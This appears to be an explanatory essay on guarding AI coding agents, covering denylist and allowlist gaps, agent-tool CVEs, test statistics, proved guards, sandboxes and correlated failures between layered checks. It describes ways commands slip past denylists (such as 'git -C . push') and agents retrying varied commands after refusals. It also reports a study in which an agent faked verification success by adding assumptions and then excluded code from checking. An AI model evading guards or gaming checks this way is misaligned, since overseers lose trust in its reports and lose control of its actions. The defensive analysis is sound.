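INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81097* (2026) concerns a tool called `execute_ruby`, which the documentation described as a read-only sandbox for running Ruby code. But the tool relied on a denylist of patterns and replacements for some of the functions that start other programs, not on isolation by the operating system. The developers overlooked one group of these functions when they introduced the tool in version 1.4.0, and the gap remained through version 1.6.0. Their fix replaced part of the denylist with an allowlist of libraries that the code could load.

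Anthropic's manual is more open about the limits of its rules, but the company still fixes gaps in its guards. *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a record published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a flaw in Claude Code's built-in check for read-only commands that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.93. Cursor also fixed the allowlist that it had called best-effort. Vendors may therefore act on reports about guards they have disclaimed, but the disclaimer means users can't count on a repair.

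Claims made after a repair need the same care as those made before it. In response to an earlier set of reports, the makers of CrewAI added shared functions that check file paths and web addresses, and now use these functions in more than 20 tools. They also removed a tool that ran code in CrewAI's own sandbox and advised people to use external sandboxes. The vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC published their statement, which ends, "All issues are fixed in current releases."

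"All issues" refers to the four CVEs in that note. The flaw in CrewAI's file-writing tool has a different number, so the sentence doesn't cover it, although a hurried reader might think it does. Users who need unsafe paths can also turn off the new path check, so the claim may not hold for a particular installation even if it is true of the released software.

When a vendor makes differing claims about a guard, the weakest claim is usually the best guide to what the vendor will defend. Cursor made its weakest claim about its allowlist in a reply to a researcher, which most users of the allowlist have probably never seen.

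### The case for keeping guards against accidents

"Best-effort" guards may still be worth having, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to get around them. If a team's agents try to delete the wrong files 100 times in a year, and the denylist covers 95 of those commands, it prevents 95 accidents. But an attacker who has read the denylist can always write the command in a form it doesn't cover, so it would prevent none of the attacks.

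*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), the only large measurement of denylists, examined 1,709 public projects' lists from an attacker's point of view. Depending on the kind of file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it failed to do so fully, partly because they left out little-known commands and multi-purpose ones that also have harmless uses. An agent doing routine work seldom needs little-known commands, so these lists may stop more accidents than the percentages suggest. But such an agent may well use multi-purpose commands, and nobody has measured how many accidents the lists prevent.

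Many of the recorded flaws are also unlikely to matter when an agent makes a mistake. To exploit the Claude Code flaw reliably, an attacker had to get their own text into the model's context. The February flaws in OpenClaw depended on commands written in unusual ways that an agent would seldom have reason to use. An advisory describing such a flaw is strong evidence against relying on the guard to stop attackers, but weak evidence against using it to prevent mistakes.

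Missing coverage is different because an agent can run into it during normal work. With Mistral Vibe's enlarged list, an agent looking for a settings file could have gone outside the project with an ordinary command, and the guard would have allowed it. An agent that confuses two folders could make the same kind of mistake with Ana's `write_file`. Developers should check whether normal work could trigger a flaw before dismissing it as something only an attacker would find.

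Simple guards are also easy to write, and a one-line rule against `git push` runs instantly and gives the same answer every time. The main danger is that people will see such a rule as a reason to remove other protections, for example by turning off a sandbox or giving the agent access to valuable data. Saying that a guard "stops the usual commands for deleting files" makes this less likely than saying it "blocks deletion", and developers can test the narrower claim.

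A guard meant to prevent accidents also has to handle agents that try again after a refusal. It works best if the harness stops the agent after a few refusals and asks a person, before the agent has tried all the familiar commands.

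## What tests, proofs and isolation can establish about a guard

A run of passed tests can put a definite limit on how often a guard fails, provided the tests resemble the inputs it will meet. Suppose the guard gives the wrong answer on a share p of those inputs, and each test is an independent random draw from them. One test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

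- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If a guard passes 300 random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A guard with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 random tests without a failure.

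In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same program many times and kept only the versions that passed 200 random tests. Passing that many tests puts the upper limit on a version's failure rate at 1.5%. On a million further random inputs, the worst of the 48 remaining versions failed 10,469 times, or 1.05%. That is within the limit, although a program with this failure rate has only a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

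### When someone chooses the inputs

Suppose a guard blocks `git push` but misses every version of the command with an option in the middle, such as `git -C . push`. If one in 5,000 ordinary commands has that form, 300 random tests have a 94% chance of not including any. The guard then passes the tests, and the 3/n limit is correct, since the failure rate in ordinary use is 0.02%. But an attacker who knows about the gap can use that form every time and always get past the guard.

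Retries also make unusual forms of commands much more common, because after a refusal the agent's next command is another attempt at the same goal rather than a random ordinary command. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) counted retries by customer-service agents working behind a guard. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or nearly two attempts per action. When the guard explained which rule the call had broken, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Fixed rules will block an identical call every time, so a retry tests the guard again only if the agent varies the call.

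Developers can write tests that imitate an attacker, such as Garware's second-path tests. These find more holes than random tests, but they aren't a random sample, so passing them doesn't show how often the guard will fail. Livshits points out that a developer's test attacks have a limited budget and must not damage anything, while a real attacker can work on one target indefinitely and learn from crashes and response times. A guard that withstands current models may also fail against later ones.

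### Denylists and allowlists as specifications

Tests can't cover every command, so a guard's safety also depends on how it handles the ones its developers never considered. A denylist allows any action it doesn't match, so it is safe only if it matches every harmful one, while an allowlist blocks whatever it doesn't match and is safe only if every action it does match is harmless.

| | Denylist | Allowlist |
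|---|---|---|
| Action nobody thought of | Runs, or goes to the user | Refused, or goes to the user |
| Missing entry | Possible hole | Unnecessary refusal or prompt |
| Entry that matches too much | Unnecessary refusal | Possible hole |

Developers can check an allowlist one entry at a time, but to check a denylist they would need to know every harmful action. A missing allowlist entry also interrupts someone's work, so users report it, while a missing denylist entry may go unnoticed until an agent or attacker takes the action it would have blocked.

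An allowlist's advantage depends on narrow entries. An entry for Python allows every program anyone could write in Python, so checking that one entry is as hard as writing a complete denylist.

Allowlists can also block a lot of useful work. Sankar and colleagues' guard, LeanGuard, refuses any action that no rule permits. In one set of tests, it let agents read data but not change any. Attacks that directly gave the agent malicious instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but agents also completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. In the telecom tests, where legitimate tasks rarely required changing anything, the success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%. The 5.9% figure therefore applies to a very strict list, and one that let agents do their jobs would probably stop fewer attacks.

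### What Amazon proved about Cedar

A machine-checked proof can cover every input, including those an attacker would choose. Developers write a mathematical specification and a proof that the program meets it, and a small checking program verifies each step of the proof.

Amazon Web Services used proofs to check the design of Cedar, its open-source language for access rules. Each rule, called a policy, either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe writing a simplified model of Cedar in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. They proved that the model allows a request only under these conditions, and that the order of the policies makes no difference.

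The proofs are about the 1,673-line model, but applications run a separate 15,693-line program written in Rust. The developers test this program by giving both versions millions of random inputs and comparing the answers. These comparisons and other random tests found 21 bugs. Work on the model and its proofs found four more in the part that checks policies for errors, including one that made the checker run forever on certain inputs. The random tests had missed that bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

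The random tests also missed a bug in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that determines whether a user belongs to a group. A policy that forbids interns from doing something depends on `in`, so a bug there could let them do it even though the proof about the model is correct. The parser, which reads the policy text, has no model, and it used to accept some malformed policies. The developers have fixed all these bugs.

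A proof about the rule engine also can't show that the rules themselves are right. Take these two policies:

```
permit(principal, action, resource);

forbid(principal, action == Action::"write", resource)
when { resource.lockd };
```

The first policy permits everything, and the second is supposed to forbid writing to locked files. But if the attribute is called `locked`, the second policy causes an error. Cedar ignores policies that cause errors, so it permits the write. The theorem that forbid policies take priority is still true, because this one never applied. Cedar has a validator that would catch the misspelling, but only if the developers run it.

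Cedar's design also lets developers compare two sets of policies mathematically. According to *Cedar* (2024), they can confirm that reorganizing the policies leaves everyone's permissions unchanged. For a guard, this comparison could reveal that a change meant only to tidy the rules now allows an action the old rules blocked.

### A proved guard for agents

LeanGuard applies the same approach to an agent's tool calls and refuses an action if any relevant rule causes an error. Its 45 rules for retail, airline and telecom agents cover 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. Some rules depend on what has already happened. For example, the agent may have to look up an order before changing it, and a customer's confirmation counts only once and only for the exact change the customer saw.

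Sankar and colleagues proved that every action LeanGuard allows satisfies these rules. In their tests, agents without the guard carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, and agents with it carried out none. When refusals came with explanations, agents with the guard completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

The zero follows from the theorem, so it doesn't show whether the rules are right. A language model drafted the rules from each company's written policy, and people corrected them. To look for gaps, the researchers had another language model compare the agents' actions with the written policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 6.5% with it. An audit of the 88 conversations flagged with the guard found mistakes by the judging model, but also requirements missing from the rules and incorrect records of customers'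 consent. In these tests, a language model replaced the confirmation screen, and the proof doesn't cover that model's mistakes.

The theorem also assumes that the guard receives accurate information about orders and accounts, and that every action with consequences goes through the guard. Ana's harness breaks the second assumption if `write_file` doesn't call the proved check.

A valid proof can also be useless if the specification is wrong. Ana's developers could prove that `text_check` accepts exactly the paths that begin with `/home/ana/site`, but it would still accept `/home/ana/site/../notes.txt`, which leads to a file outside that directory. The specification should have required the file itself to be inside `/home/ana/site`.

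### AI-written proofs and what they cost

Proofs have traditionally taken too much expert time for most software, but AI agents can now write many of them cheaply. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 1,325 theorems about 1,007 small Rust programs. It proved them all in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Asymptotic, which makes the verifier, ran the test.

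Agents have also proved theorems about much larger programs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The two researchers designed the overall approach and wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper. In *SafeJIT* (2026), one researcher and a team of agents took four weeks to write and verify an engine that translates programs into machine code as they run.

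At these prices, verifying the logic of a small path guard is affordable. Writing the specification is harder. On the same Rust problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description 92% of the time but a correct specification only 48% of the time. Serbanuta and colleagues' agents started with specifications that experts had already reviewed.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows how a specification can miss a serious error. Agents wrote nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software, and a tool verified all 49,280 required conditions. For most modules, these conditions ruled out crashes and memory errors but didn't establish that the program computed the right result. In the module for secure connections, the agent had swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. The module passed every check but failed to exchange its first encrypted message with standard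 software.

The agent also cheated by telling the tool to assume some conditions it couldn't prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification. Serbanuta and colleagues' system guards against such tricks by rejecting any proof that changes the theorem or adds assumptions. Anyone relying on an AI-written proof should ask for this kind of check and then read the theorem.

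Philipp estimates that AI reduced the human time needed for the work by a factor of 20 to 40, but bases this on a single comparison with a junior developer.

### What a sandbox guarantees

A command guard checks the text of a command, but a sandbox acts later, when a running program tries to open a file or connect to a server through the operating system. If the sandbox blocks network access, a push to a remote server fails whether the agent uses `git` or a Python script.

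With a sandbox, the safety claim changes from "this command is safe" to "this process cannot reach that server". Developers no longer need to anticipate every way to write a command, but they do have to start the process inside the sandbox, configure the limits correctly and trust the system that enforces them. Vyskočil and colleagues state that they trust the host computer, its kernel and the container software, and that their design doesn't address escapes from the container.

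Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof replaces part of that trust with evidence. It shows that an unverified program in xv6's sandbox can't modify files except through files already open when it started. But the program can still print anything on the screen, and the proof doesn't rule out data leaks between programs. xv6 is also far simpler than the systems most agents run on.

No sandbox can stop an agent from misusing the access it has been given. If Ana's agent may write to `site`, it can delete every page there, and if it may send code to a server, it can send a password too. Vyskočil and colleagues therefore recommend keeping secrets where the agent can't read them, including the key its own software uses to connect to the language model.

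Developers can reduce the opportunity for misuse by granting an agent fewer permissions. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent needs each permission that a project's instruction files request. It runs the same task with all the requested permissions and again with one removed. If the results pass the same tests both times, that permission was unnecessary. The method flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file. It has to account for overlapping permissions, because removing permission to read a file has no effect if another permission covers the whole folder. It can't show whether an agent will misuse a permission that the task needs.

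### Why layers don't simply multiply

Many harnesses combine a command guard, a reviewing model and a sandbox. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 1%. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss 1% only if the second check does as well on the actions the first one missed as on any others. If the second check misses half of those actions, the two together miss 5%. If it misses all of them, it adds nothing. Even a correctly calculated 1% applies only to a particular mix of actions, and an attacker can keep adjusting an action that passes the first check until it also passes the second.

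In the best-known test of independence, from 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program from a specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. As Ron and colleagues recount, every program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than if their errors had been independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

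Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 48 agent-written programs mentioned earlier. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

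Letting the majority decide in every possible group of three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, so much of the gain probably came from outvoting it. Guards have an advantage over majority voting because a harness can refuse an action if any single check flags it, but this works only if at least one check doesn't share the mistake.

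In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share that were fully correct from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures also coincided more strongly on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed value, and those are the inputs an attacker is likely to try.

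### One model as author, tester and reviewer

The same language model may write a guard, test it and review it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often a model's tests catch faults in code the same model wrote. Tests written later in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out faults that were easy to find, and the five models they tested are not among the strongest.

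Tests may miss errors because the model writing them has seen the faulty code, rather than because the same model wrote both. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) reports on models that had to repair programs after a library changed. Tests written by the model that made the repair let through 16.1% of the wrong repairs on average, and tests by other models let through 18.7%. This gives no sign that models are especially bad at catching their own errors. But when a model had misunderstood the notes describing the change, its tests tended to repeat the misunderstanding. Ana's developers could reduce the influence of faulty code by asking for tests in a new conversation that contains the invariant but not the code. To reduce the risk of a repeated misunderstanding, a person would have to check that the tests interpret the invariant correctly.

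Using a second model may help a review find more errors. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study was small, and Song had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

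Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Song reports that in this study, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, random guesses would agree a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. These results come from exam questions rather than reviews of guards, but they are a reason not to treat agreement among several AI reviewers as independent confirmation.

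A path check and a sandbox should be less likely to fail together than two language models, because they work in different ways. But they can still fail together if they share a setting that is wrong. Suppose Ana's harness uses `ROOT` for both the path check and the sandbox's list of writable folders. If someone fixes a permission error by changing `ROOT` from `/home/ana/site` to `/home/ana`, both layers will let the agent overwrite `/home/ana/notes.txt`.
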